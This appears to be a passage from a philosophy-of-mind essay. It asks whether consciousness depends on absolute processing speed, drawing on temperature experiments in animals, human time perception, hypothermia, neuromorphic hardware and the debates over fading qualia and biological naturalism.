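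A second, slower rhythm in the same ganglion moves the teeth in the crab's stomach. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* describes experiments that heated the ganglion but not the nerve centres that feed into it. The slow rhythm did not speed up, although it had in earlier work. Heat can also stop a stomach rhythm, and *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* reports that chemical signals from elsewhere in the nervous system can restore it. The circuit therefore depends on signals from outside the ganglion to cope with temperature changes.

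Nobody supposes that 30 neurons in a crab's stomach feel anything, but the whole crab is a more serious candidate for sentience, and British law has recognised crabs as sentient since 2022. If crabs are sentient, a crab goes on having experiences on a day when its stomach rhythm changes speed several times over. However, the stomach rhythm is only a rough guide to the pace of the crab's brain, which is what would matter for experience.

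### Cooling part of a songbird's brain

A zebra finch keeps its brain at a steady warm temperature, so evolution has had less reason to prepare it for sudden cooling. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) fitted ten finches with a small electric device that cooled HVC, a forebrain area involved in singing. A finch repeats a phrase that lasts half a second to a second and is made of syllables about a tenth of a second long. Cooling lengthened the phrase in every bird, by 17% to 45%.

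The song slowed on every timescale. For each degree of cooling, the phrase stretched by an average of 2.8%, the structure within syllables by 2.9% and the silences between them by 3.7%. Apart from their timing, the sounds hardly changed. Long and Fee suggest that HVC's neurons fire one after another like falling dominoes, each producing a single burst of about 6 milliseconds per phrase, and that cold adds a small delay at each step.

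They also cooled RA, the next area along the pathway, by up to 10 °C. This cut the spontaneous firing of RA's neurons by a factor of 2.5 in anaesthetised birds. In singing birds, it had no detectable effect on the song's timing once Long and Fee had allowed for the slight cooling of HVC nearby. A large change in the speed of one brain area can therefore leave behaviour unaffected when another area controls the timing.

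There is an HVC on each side of the brain. When Long and Fee cooled only one, the song slowed, but less than when they cooled both. Only some syllables stretched, but the song stayed intact. So the two sides stayed coordinated even though one was colder.

A stretch of 2.8% per degree corresponds to a Q10 of only about 1.3, well below the value of about 3 for gating, perhaps partly because the song's timing also depends on loops through areas that the device left warm. Long and Fee do not rule this out. If so, the cooled area slowed down relative to the rest of the loop.

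This coordination holds only over a limited range of cooling. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes similar cooling in seven canaries. Cooling by up to 5 °C stretched their syllables, but further cooling broke many of the complex syllables into shorter pieces. A slowed system can therefore lose its pattern instead of producing it more slowly, which is relevant to hypothermia.

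A singing finch is awake, and most people who study animal minds would presume that it has experiences. These experiments make it unlikely that a bird's wakefulness depends on a precise match between the speeds of all its brain areas. They cannot show whether singing felt different to the birds, because Long and Fee measured only the song, and nobody knows whether HVC contributes to what a bird feels.

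### Swordfish with heated eyes

Swordfish have an eye muscle that works as a heater. *Warm eyes provide superior vision in swordfishes* (Fritsches, Brill and Warrant, 2005) reports that the muscle keeps the eyes and brain up to 10–15 °C warmer than the water, and measures how this warmth affects the flicker fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Depending on how deep the fish dives, its warm eyes can follow flicker more than ten times faster than eyes at water temperature could.

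Live Science's *Fish Eyes Adjust Shutter Speed to Track Prey* gives the flicker limit of fish eyes as about 2 Hz at 6 °C and 40 Hz at 21 °C. This is a Q10 of more than 7, whereas Donner's review *Temporal vision* (2021) gives a Q10 of only 2 to 3 for the light-sensitive cells of amphibians. The flicker limit probably exaggerates the change in speed. A flicker becomes invisible when the eye's response to it is too small to distinguish from background noise, so the limit depends on the size of the response and the amount of noise as well as on how fast the cells work.

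Temperature is only one influence on how fast a fish can see. Landgren, Fritsches and colleagues found that the eye of the escolar, a slow-moving predator, could follow flicker up to about 9 Hz at 23 °C. A swordfish eye at almost the same temperature can follow flicker more than four times as fast.

The purpose of the swordfish's heater fits environment dependence well. The squid it hunts stay at water temperature, so heating its eyes and brain lets the fish see quickly relative to its prey. But this only explains why fast vision is useful to a swordfish, not whether slow vision would involve less experience.

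The researchers measured retinas removed from dead fish because live swordfish, one researcher told Live Science, are "too big and angry" to work with. A retina in a dish presumably sees nothing, so its responses show only how quickly information could reach the brain, which might still discard much of it. Donner gives a human example in which a light alternates rapidly between two colours. Neurons as far along as the primary visual cortex follow the alternation, but the person does not see it.

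*Walking bumblebees see faster* reports that a bumblebee's eyes respond more quickly while it walks, because its flight muscles produce heat that warms its head. If bees have visual experience, it evidently continues when their eyes speed up, though the recordings again came from the eye.

### Flicker across species

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, compared flicker fusion in 34 vertebrate species, from 14 Hz in the European eel to 120 Hz in a ground squirrel. Some values came from recordings of the eye's electrical response and others from tests in which animals had learned to respond to flicker. The researchers allowed for how closely the species were related and fitted the equation

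$$F = 118.6 + 13.2\,\log_{10} q - 0.0002\,M - 41\,L$$

where $F$ is the flicker fusion frequency in Hz, $q$ the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram, $M$ the body mass in grams, and $L$ equals 1 for animals that live in dim light and 0 for the rest. For a human the equation gives about 66 Hz, and the measured value is 60.

Metabolic rate has a small effect on the fastest flicker an animal can see. Using ten times as much energy per gram raises the limit by only 13 Hz, while living in dim light lowers it by 41 Hz. A budgerigar uses 150 times as much energy per gram as a loggerhead turtle (after correcting the turtle's figure to 25 °C), yet it sees flicker up to 75 Hz and the turtle up to 40 Hz. A rat uses nearly six times as much energy per gram as a human, but its limit is lower, at 39 Hz. Healy and colleagues suggest that fast vision takes a lot of energy and is worthwhile only if the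 animal can act on what it sees, which is difficult with a large body.

The equation is open to doubt. Twenty of the 34 values came from studies that may not have reached the species' true maximum, though the pattern survived when Healy and colleagues allowed for this. Donner complains that much published work on flicker records light levels and temperatures poorly. The equation also failed a later test on the pied flycatcher, a small bird that catches insects in flight. It predicts 95 Hz, according to *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, but Donner reports that one flycatcher reached 146 Hz.

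Other animals extend the range. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review, gives 0.57 Hz for a giant land snail. Day-flying insects have the fastest eyes, at up to 240 Hz. The review lists a beetle at 300–500 Hz, but Donner points out that the beetle was responding to heat with a separate organ.

Donner's own evidence is about the cells that detect light. In different vertebrates, the cells' responses to a brief flash have almost the same shape but differ in duration by a factor of 50, or more than 100 if the animals' temperatures differ as well. A formula that Alan Hodgkin, Denis Baylor and Trevor Lamb devised in the 1970s for turtle cones fits many of these responses:

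$$r(t) = A\,e^{-t/\tau}\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)^{n-1}$$

Here $A$ sets the size of the response, $n$ is the number of stages, usually between 3 and 7, and $\tau$ is a time constant. The response peaks at $t = \tau\ln n$. Changing $\tau$ stretches or squeezes the curve without altering its shape. So evolution has changed the pace of these cells many times while keeping the pattern. Flies' eyes produce nearly the same curve by an entirely different chemical mechanism. This doesn't show that experience is equally flexible, since the first cells in the eye could change a lot while the rest of the brain kept its usual pace.

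### A mouse and an elephant

If metabolism set the pace of experience, mice and elephants should differ greatly. Among animals in general, metabolic rate per gram falls roughly with the fourth root of body mass. A 4,000 kg elephant weighs 200,000 times as much as a 20 g mouse, so a gram of mouse uses about

$$\left(\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{20}\right)^{1/4} = 200{,}000^{1/4} \approx 21$$

times as much energy as a gram of elephant. Their hearts differ by a similar factor, with about 600 beats a minute in the mouse and 30 in the elephant.

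The difference is much smaller in the brain. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski estimated in 2007 that the energy a gram of brain uses falls with brain volume to the power of about 0.15. A mouse's brain weighs 0.4 grams and an elephant's about 5 kilograms, so the factor is

$$\left(\frac{5{,}000}{0.4}\right)^{0.15} \approx 4$$

if the trend continues that far, since his largest brain was a human one. Even this fourfold difference probably overstates the difference in pace, because a gram of mouse brain also contains many more neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, another neuroscientist, estimated in 2011 that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in rodents and primates whatever the size of the brain. Mice and elephants also have similar body temperatures, which gives their channels similar conditions to work in.

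Both animals are presumably conscious, but it would be a mistake to conclude that experience survives a 21-fold change in speed. The 21-fold difference applies to the whole body, and most of it disappears in the organ that matters. (Healy's equation cannot help with the elephant. Its heaviest animal was a 354 kg leatherback turtle, and for a 4,000 kg animal it predicts a flicker fusion frequency far below zero.)

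Signals have farther to travel in larger animals. A signal from an elephant's foot may take 30 milliseconds or more to reach the spinal cord, whereas a mouse's takes about one. The channels at either end open at roughly the same speed in both animals. Evolution has therefore greatly changed the ratio of travel time to channel opening time outside the brain, and changed it less inside the brain, without any sign that large mammals lack experience.

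### Fevers, hot baths and cold water

Unlike crabs and finches, people can report how fast time seems to pass. In 1933 the physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his wife, who had a fever, thought he had been away for much longer than he had. He asked her to count to 60 at one number per second and repeated the test as her temperature changed. The higher her fever, the faster she counted. Hoagland proposed that the brain contains a chemical clock that speeds up with heat.

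If such a clock runs $c$ times too fast, a person who tries to count out a minute will stop after $60/c$ seconds. With a Q10 of 3, a fever of 39 °C gives

$$c = 3^{0.2} \approx 1.25$$

and the minute ends after 48 seconds. As Hancock (1993), in *Body Temperature Influences on Time Perception*, points out, a strict version of the hypothesis also predicts that the effect of temperature will be equally steep in everyone. One chemical reaction should have the same activation energy in every brain, so a plot of the logarithm of the clock's speed against $1/T$ should have the same slope for each person.

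*Feeling the heat* (Wearden and Penton-Voak, 1995) reviewed studies from 1927 to 1993. In almost all of them, subjective time ran faster when people were warmer than normal. It ran slower when they were colder, but few studies had tested this. Most of the studies reviewed used durations under 100 seconds, which the volunteers probably judged by counting. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought heat most likely had its effect by changing people's level of arousal. Someone in an uncomfortably hot room might count fast for the same reason that a nervous speaker talks fast.

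Later work supports the effect but doesn't settle its cause. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (2019), van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues warmed volunteers in a bath and found that they underestimated an interval they had learned beforehand. *Frequency matters*, a 2023 review, considers the effect particularly reliable for durations between a few seconds and a minute. *The Clamping of End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Does Not Influence Cognitive Function Performance* reports that a higher core temperature slightly shortened reaction times on some tasks without reducing accuracy.

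Judgements of time can also shift without any change in temperature. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, trained rats to classify intervals as long or short and recorded from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Activity there ran faster when a rat judged an interval to be long and slower when it judged it to be short. The rats' judgements apparently depended on the pace of certain neurons relative to the interval, and that pace can vary while the rest of the brain works as usual.

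These findings are about judged duration, and they depend on comparison with an external clock. If Hoagland's watch and everything else around his wife had changed pace with her brain, she would have noticed nothing, like the occupant of the half-speed room.

### Deep hypothermia

As the body cools, people usually become confused once their core temperature falls below about 35 °C and lose consciousness at around 30 to 28 °C, though this varies considerably between individuals. The brain's electrical activity largely stops at about 18 °C. Surgeons cool patients to such temperatures so that they can stop the circulation while operating on the aorta, and the patients can wake up afterwards with their memories intact. A skier trapped under ice in Norway in 1999 recovered after her core temperature fell to 13.7 °C.

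A defender of absolute-rate dependence might see this as the missing evidence, because the channels of an unconscious person at 28 °C are slow. With a Q10 of 3, cooling from 37 °C slows gating by a factor of

$$3^{0.9} \approx 2.7$$

and so consciousness would seem to need channels that run at more than about a third of their normal speed.

But cooling does much more to a brain than slow it down. Ion channel gating slows much more than diffusion, so the ratio of gating speed to diffusion speed falls by about half. Neurons release transmitter less reliably. Heartbeat and breathing slow too, and the brain may get too little blood, though it also needs less. These changes affect some brain areas more than others, and the brainstem areas that keep the cortex awake are also vulnerable.

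Hypothermic people slur their words, stumble and make strange decisions, and some take off their clothes in the snow. These symptoms look like failing coordination. If the brain slowed evenly, speech would be slow but orderly, like a recording played too slowly. The canaries' song showed the same kind of transition on a small scale, first stretching and then breaking up.

Cold-blooded animals help to distinguish the effects of slowness from those of disorder. Fish swim, feed and learn in water far colder than 28 °C. Their proteins have adapted to the cold, so some of their channels are faster than ours would be at that temperature, but usually not fast enough to cancel the slowing. If fish are conscious, as many biologists now think, then a human brain at 28 °C is probably not too slow for experience. More likely, its parts, which evolved to work together at 37 °C, no longer do. Someone who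 doubts that fish feel anything can reject this conclusion, so hypothermia does not refute absolute-rate dependence, but it isn't good evidence for it either.

### How wide is the range?

The comparisons use different measures of speed, so it is unsafe to multiply them together. The table lists the widest spans. The figure for people is calculated from a Q10 of 3.

| Comparison | What varies | Span |
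|---|---|---|
| Conscious people, from about 30 to 41 °C | Estimated speed of gating | 3 times |
| Crab ganglion, from 7 to 23 °C | Pyloric rhythm | 4 times |
| Vertebrates, from eel to flycatcher | Flicker fusion | 10 times |
| Light-sensitive cells in different vertebrates | Duration of response to a flash | 50 to over 100 times |
| Animals generally, from snail to flying insect | Flicker fusion | 420 times |

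The first row is the most secure evidence because only people can report that they are conscious, though even they are often confused at both ends of the range. The third depends on the common view that vertebrates in general have experiences. The last depends on snails and insects having experiences, which is much more controversial. Flicker fusion also measures only one sense, in animals with very different eyes and habits. So a factor of about three is well supported for gating, and a factor of ten is plausible for the speed of vision. This evidence could support a factor of 420 at most, and only if one were very generous about which animals feel.

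The accelerated circuit also runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, whereas much of the animal range is slower than us. The snail's flicker limit is about a hundred times lower than ours, but the fastest insect's is only four times higher. A human whose vision ran a thousand times faster would see flicker up to 60,000 Hz, which is 250 times the limit of the fastest living eyes.

The gap is no reason to think that experience stops somewhere above the speed of a fly. Proteins and diffusion limit how fast an animal's nervous system can run, so we would expect to find no animals in the gap whether or not experience is possible there. We also can't safely extrapolate from the threefold range in people to a thousandfold speed-up, which is equivalent to more than six threefold speed-ups in a row. Living tissue lets us test perhaps one or two of those.

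## What would an accelerated circuit lack, and would its speed be the reason?

An accelerated circuit differs from a living brain in both speed and material. Nobody can speed up a brain a thousandfold, so the practical way to separate the two effects is to slow the circuit to the brain's speed. This removes only the difference in speed, so anyone who still doubts that the circuit has experience must be objecting to something besides speed.

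### Two differences at once

Combining the two differences gives four systems:

| | At the brain's speed | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Living tissue | A human brain | A brain with rescaled physics |
| Analog circuit | A slow electronic copy of a brain | The accelerated circuit |

The brain and the accelerated circuit sit in opposite corners, so denying that the circuit is conscious is compatible with three different positions on what experience requires:

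| Experience requires | Brain | Sped-up tissue | Slow circuit | Accelerated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living material only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The brain's speed only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | No | No | No |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who think experience requires only the right speed should accept the slow circuit. People who think it requires living material should reject the circuit, whether or not they also require the right speed. Those who do and those who don't disagree only about sped-up tissue, which would take different laws of nature and so falls outside biological naturalism as defined earlier. We can therefore compare only their reasons for rejecting the slow circuit. If someone's reason doesn't mention speed, a speed requirement is an extra claim that needs its own argument.

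### Artificial neurons at the brain's pace

Engineers have already built small versions of the slow circuit. The one most like BrainScaleS is Neurogrid, which Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford described in 2014. It also has analog silicon neurons that exchange digital spikes, but its transistors pass much smaller currents, so its million or so neurons run at biological speed on a few watts. Someone who objected to BrainScaleS only because of its speed should consider an enlarged Neurogrid a far better candidate for consciousness. None of the biological naturalists discussed so far has suggested anything like this.

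Several other devices that run at about the brain's pace use a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a single-memristor artificial neuron that recovers within a millisecond of firing, about as quickly as a biological one. Each cycle uses 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules). The device in *Low Power FA2PbI4/SiO2 Bilayer Memristors with Pt Nanoparticles* charges with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, like a typical cell membrane. It needs 30 milliseconds to relax after a spike, so it is slower than most neurons.

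*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* describes a device in which clusters of silver atoms drift between two electrodes until they form a conducting thread, which later breaks. The researchers compared the device's spikes with recordings from three areas of the cortex in awake macaques. They could make a single device imitate the irregular firing in each area by adjusting its voltage, temperature or the part of the circuit that sets its characteristic time. The device's pace therefore depends partly on settings that engineers can tune to match a monkey's neurons.

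In 2025 Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron that matches both the voltage and the timing of biological neurons. It uses protein wires grown by bacteria and works at about a tenth of a volt, close to the size of a nerve impulse. It is partly made of protein, as biological neurons are, but it isn't alive, since nothing in it replaces the wires when they wear out.

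Organic electrochemical neurons use soft plastics that conduct both ions and electrons. Prudnikov, Yoon and Kleemann (2026), in *SOMA*, describe one made from a single plastic, PEDOT:PSS, and also describe a two-neuron unit in which one neuron inhibits the other. Simone Fabiano's group at Linköping University reported in 2023 that its neurons could fire nearly 100 times a second and that ions and neurotransmitters in the surrounding fluid changed how they fired.

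Organic devices tend to be slow. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), quotes a review that attributes their "slow operation" to the low mobility of charge carriers in organic materials. An artificial neuron made of organic materials can thus run at a similar speed to a living neuron for an unrelated reason. If the brain's speed matters only as a sign of some biological process, this similarity gives little reason to think that the artificial neuron has that process.

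Fluidic devices use dissolved ions, as neurons do. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes a design by Paul Robin, Nikita Kavokine and Lydéric Bocquet that couples two extremely narrow channels, a fast one standing in for sodium channels and a slow one for potassium channels. Ions accumulate until the voltage reaches a threshold, and then the device fires. The original 2021 study only simulated this neuron. Members of the group have built nanofluidic channels with a memory of past voltages, but that memory lasted for minutes or hours, so salt water and narrow pores do not by themselves produce a neuron's timing.

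*Relaxation Time of Multipore Nanofluidic Memristors for Neuromorphic Applications* (Rivera-Sierra, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements showing that the response time of membranes with many pores depends on the voltage, as it does in Hodgkin and Huxley's channels. Some designs combine fluids with electronics, such as the one in *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency*, which joins a solid memristor to a solution of iron ions.

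In 2022 researchers in China and Singapore built an artificial neuron that detects dopamine and, when it fires, heats a gel that releases more dopamine to nearby cells. Unlike Neurogrid, it turns a chemical signal into an electrical one and back. Given his proposal, Block could consistently regard it as closer to what consciousness needs than any of the devices above, even if the gel took far longer than a synapse to respond.

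### Replacing neurons, then turning up the speed

Someone who accepts that silicon can support experience might argue for the accelerated circuit in two stages, by replacing a brain's neurons at normal speed and then speeding up the result. The first stage is a well-known argument from David Chalmers. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a series of operations that replace a person's neurons with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron would have, so the person's behaviour never changes. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a red apple.)

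If silicon cannot support experience, the person's experience must disappear at some point as silicon replaces the neurons. It might vanish in one operation, in which case replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion ends it. Or it might fade, in which case someone in the series sees only the faintest pink but sincerely insists that the apple is bright red, and is otherwise perfectly rational. Chalmers considers both outcomes very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain has the same experience as the original.

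In a second version, surgeons leave part of the brain in place, install a silicon duplicate beside it, and add a switch that determines which one is in use. If the two produced different experiences, the apple could go from looking red to looking blue and back as someone flipped the switch, and the person would never notice.

Even if these arguments succeed, they apply only to the slow circuit. Philosophers who discuss them usually require a functional duplicate to pass through corresponding states at corresponding times, and a brain-like circuit that runs a thousand times too fast does not meet the timing requirement.

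The second stage has to cover the rest of the distance. Suppose that the silicon brain lives in an artificial environment, and that a dial speeds up both by 1% at a time. The number of steps $n$ needed to reach a thousandfold speed-up is

$$n = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.01} \approx 694$$

If a dial sped up every process in a brain by 1% at each step, the ratios between their rates would stay the same, and the person would describe their experiences in the same words at every setting. If experience vanished at one step, a 1% increase in speed would have ended it, although a fever can speed up the gating of ion channels by a quarter and leave a person conscious. If experience faded over hundreds of steps, then at around the 347th, when the brain ran at 32 times its normal speed, the person would have dim experiences and describe them as vivid.

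Suppose we turn the dial straight to a thousand times normal speed for one millisecond, then back to normal. The person will have lived through a second of their own time and will remember it in the usual detail. If experience needs the brain's normal pace, they will remember that second even though they experienced nothing during it.

Surgeons can replace neurons one at a time, but nobody could speed them up one at a time, because a single fast neuron among slow ones would fire at the wrong moments. Every intermediate case in the acceleration stage is therefore a complete brain running at an intermediate speed, and no part of it is more suspect than any other.

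Block thinks that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on electrochemical signalling, the chips preserve everything that leads the person to say "bright red" but remove what made the experience red. We should then expect the person's reports to stay the same as the experience disappears. Chalmers finds such a person implausible, but Block thinks this is what would happen if mechanisms matter. The person's insistence can't settle the dispute, because the surgeons chose chips that would produce it whether or not the experience remained.

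Godfrey-Smith rejects an earlier step, the claim that a chip could perfectly duplicate a neuron. Small differences in billions of chips could together change how the person behaves, and the person might complain that the apple looks pale. Chalmers could then no longer assume that the person notices nothing, which is the premise that makes fading so implausible.

Chalmers's principle is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's doubts. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the laws of nature might restrict the required organisation to systems of neurons, glia and similar materials. Chalmers would then be right that organisation is what matters, but only brains would have it. Mogensen also gives a separate reply, which assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. If it is sometimes unclear whether anyone is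 conscious, experience could fade without passing through a stage at which someone definitely sees faint pink. The boundary could be just as vague along a scale of speeds, so the dial argument is no stronger than the original in this respect.

Block and Godfrey-Smith both object to a step that comes before anyone turns the dial. Block doubts that the slow silicon brain would be conscious, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that surgeons could make one that works as the brain did, so neither has to say what would happen at higher speeds. A defender of absolute-rate dependence could accept that the slow silicon brain would be conscious and then reply, as Block does, that the argument begs the question, here against anyone who thinks that pace matters. That reply would be fair, but it would give no reason to think that pace matters.

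### What would slowing the circuit supply?

The following table sets out what each view discussed so far would say the circuit lacks.

| View | What the accelerated circuit lacks | Would slowing it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Whatever neurons do to cause experience | He gives no reason to think so |
| Seth | A metabolism and a living body to regulate | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | Diffuse rhythms and nanoscale chemistry in water | No |
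| Block | Signals that alternate between electrical and chemical form | No |
| Cao | Molecules that do several connected jobs at once | No |
| Milinkovic and Aru | The brain's dense coupling across many scales | No |
| Cook, Carvalho and Damasio | Ions rushing into a living cell | No |
| McFadden | A field that helps to control when neurons fire | No |
| Pockett | The pattern of a brain's electromagnetic field | Only if the pattern includes frequency |

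Pockett's theory is the one possible exception. If her field patterns include frequency, slowing the circuit would correct one of its faults. But the circuit's charges would still be in different places from a brain's, so its field would have the wrong shape.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* draws a distinction much like the one between Type A and Type B views. The distinction explains why so many answers in the last column are "no". If consciousness requires a particular mechanism for its own sake, a circuit without that mechanism isn't conscious at any speed. If consciousness requires only the role that the mechanism plays, speed might matter when the role has a deadline, such as correcting a fall in blood pressure, but an accelerated circuit would easily meet it.

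Schwitzgebel makes a similar division in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and challenges each side. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding that computers can't match some broad ability of conscious animals, Searle as holding that matching abilities would not be enough, and Block as exploring both ideas. Those who emphasise abilities have to name one that consciousness requires and show that machines could not realistically have it. If frogs are conscious, for example, these philosophers have to explain why no computer could ever do what a frog does. Schwitzgebel counts speed in the computer's favour, because fast digital steps can closely approximate continuous and parallel processes.

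Schwitzgebel challenges those who emphasise low-level processes mainly by appealing to aliens. Intelligent beings have plausibly evolved elsewhere from different materials, and it would be an odd coincidence if only those with our chemistry were conscious. The same argument applies to pace, since creatures from a much colder world, built from different molecules, would probably think at a different speed. If they argued about philosophy and mourned their dead, it would be very hard to justify denying that they feel anything just because their equivalent of an ion channel takes a second to open. A biological naturalist can reply that such creatures may not exist. Schwitzgebel accepts that a low-level requirement could still be true, but thinks its defenders have to argue for it.

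He adds that such a requirement separates consciousness from psychology. Two systems could learn, speak, cooperate and plan equally well, yet only one would be conscious. The problem is especially clear for absolute-rate dependence, because chemical signalling at least affects what a neuron does, whereas the occupant of the half-speed room could detect no difference.

Kleiner thinks biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they name a property such as self-maintenance or predictive processing, engineers may soon build it into a machine, and they will have to count the machine as alive or conscious. If they always choose properties that machines don't yet have instead, their theory merely describes whatever difference between organisms and machines remains at the time. He suspects that self-maintenance, for example, may be useful to AI systems for the same reasons it was useful in evolution.

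The dilemma is less damaging than it sounds for someone like Seth, who can accept that a machine with a real metabolism would be alive. Looking for what consciousness depends on is also different from looking for whatever machines lack. But the dilemma seriously weakens any proposal that relies on speed, since machines such as Neurogrid already run at the brain's speed.

Kleiner's point also suggests a better test than slowing the circuit, which is to give a fast machine the things it lacks without changing its speed. The machine might regulate an equally fast body and replace its own parts, which would have a half-life of ten minutes, compared with a week for a neuron's proteins. Seth's objection about metabolism would then be much weaker. His argument doesn't depend on a half-life of a week, so if he still objected, he would presumably question whether the machine's upkeep was the right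 kind of process.

### Materials that matter at other speeds

A biological naturalist could answer that this separates speed from material too sharply. What a brain can do depends on the exact properties of its parts, including their speeds. Two examples from electronics support this general point but also show that it is not specific to biological speeds.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip with no clock. He started with 50 random configurations of 100 cells, tested how well each could tell a tone of 1,000 Hz from one of 10,000 Hz, and bred new configurations from the best. After several thousand generations, the evolved circuit separated the tones perfectly, although each cell responded in nanoseconds and each cycle of the tones lasted at least a tenth of a millisecond.

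Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. He could disable most of its cells without harm. But disabling some cells that had no visible connection to the output made the circuit perform worse, so they were probably influencing the others through unintended electrical effects. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved and failed outside that range. It also performed less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip.

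This circuit depends on the physical details of one piece of silicon at one range of temperatures. Heating changes its delays by different amounts and upsets the relations between them, much as heat can upset a neuron. Yet its parts respond about a million times faster than an ion channel. So a system can depend on its material, and even on the timing of that material, without depending on anything like the brain's timing. (Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and these were much more robust. A system that evolves under one set of conditions may depend on them without needing to.)

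The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed a more deliberate version of this dependence in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward learning algorithm. In an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, so if a machine breaks, the same program can run on another. Hinton calls such programs immortal and points out that the separation is expensive, because every chip has to follow instructions exactly.

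Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. Engineers would build cheap analog hardware without knowing its precise properties, and each machine would learn settings that suited its own peculiarities. Nobody could copy those settings to another machine, so what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. Some of its knowledge could be passed on, but only by training a second machine to give the same answers. Hinton's aim was to save energy, and he suggested that this may be the only way to run a network with a trillion adjustable connections on a few watts.

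Computation can be mortal in this sense at any speed. BrainScaleS is already slightly mortal, because engineers have to calibrate each of its neuron circuits individually, and it runs far faster than a brain. If consciousness required mortal computation, a fast analog chip would be a better candidate than a perfectly reliable digital computer that simulated neurons in real time.

Chirimuuta gives the most developed argument that brains depend on their material in this way. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for all of its known capacities and engineers could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. An ordinary digital computer probably qualifies, but she argues that a brain does not. A simple description, such as a network of spiking units, leaves out too many of the brain's capacities, and a description that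 included all the relevant chemistry would be far too difficult to implement in any other material.

Her reason for expecting this is that evolution had to be thrifty. She illustrates the idea with a person who signals with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each position carries one bit of information. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, each position carries

$$\log_2 16 = 4$$

bits, with the same arm. The richer code uses more of what an arm can do, and is correspondingly harder to transfer to a lamp that can only be on or off. Chirimuuta argues that brains had to exploit their cells' properties in this way because neurons are expensive. Digital computers do the opposite, and even spend energy on fans to keep irrelevant properties such as temperature from affecting the results.

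When speed comes up in Chirimuuta's argument, the problem is usually that a material is too slow. For example, nobody could build a Babbage machine, a mechanical computer of gears and levers, big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. An accelerated circuit would not have this problem. Chirimuuta does say that the time course of a process affects whether an implementation is feasible, and she allows a formal description to include the system's dynamics. A description that gave every duration in seconds would exclude a faster copy, but one that gave only relative durations would not. She doesn't need to choose between them, because she objects to neuromorphic hardware for copying the brain's electrical spikes and leaving out its chemistry.

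Her argument is good evidence that engineers will find brains hard to copy. It is weaker as an argument about what could be conscious, because a process that takes many resources can still be possible, and engineers don't face the same resource limits as evolution. She concludes that artificial intelligence with all human capacities, including consciousness, is not feasible on digital hardware, but leaves open whether analog machines could come closer. She also allows that artificial networks might have an alien form of cognition. If she is right, an accelerated circuit that copies a human brain may never exist, but a slow version would be no easier to build.

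### Could a machine be too fast to need consciousness?

One argument does treat a machine's speed as a reason to doubt that it is conscious. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, credit it to the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz. Human consciousness brings together information from many parts of the brain, and a brain may need to do this because it is too slow and too limited to handle everything separately. A computer that can process vast amounts of data at once might do the same tasks without any such integration, and it would then do unconsciously what takes people conscious effort.

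Signals in a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster than the fastest nerve impulses. Farisco and colleagues describe how delays also add up across successive synapses. By their account, psychological events take roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, and a sight or sound may take about 300 milliseconds to reach consciousness.

However, the argument is about whether a machine needs consciousness, not whether it has it. People with calculators rarely need to do mental arithmetic, but they still can. If consciousness evolved to cope with limited capacity, a designer with unlimited capacity might never have a reason to build it, but a designer who copied a brain would also have copied its mechanisms for integration.

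Suppose that a situation lasts for a time $T$ and calls for $D$ operations, and that a system can perform $C$ operations per second. The system's load is

$$L = \frac{D}{CT}$$

When the load $L$ is well above 1, the system cannot do everything and has to select what matters. If a brain can do 20 operations per second and a one-second event requires 100, its load is 5. A copy that runs a thousand times faster has a load of 0.005 in the same room. If its surroundings also run a thousand times faster, the event lasts a millisecond and the load is 5 again. The argument therefore depends on speed relative to the environment, and it no longer applies if the environment is accelerated by the same factor.

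Even in the ordinary room, the fast copy would work in the same way as the original. A fast copy of a chess player's brain would consider the same few moves as the original, in the same order, and finish sooner, whereas a chess program can use its speed to examine millions of moves, most of them hopeless. On workspace theories, the surge of activity that accompanies conscious perception would occur after 300 microseconds instead of 300 milliseconds. The copy would then have a long wait before its opponent moved, but people who are waiting with nothing to do are usually still conscious.

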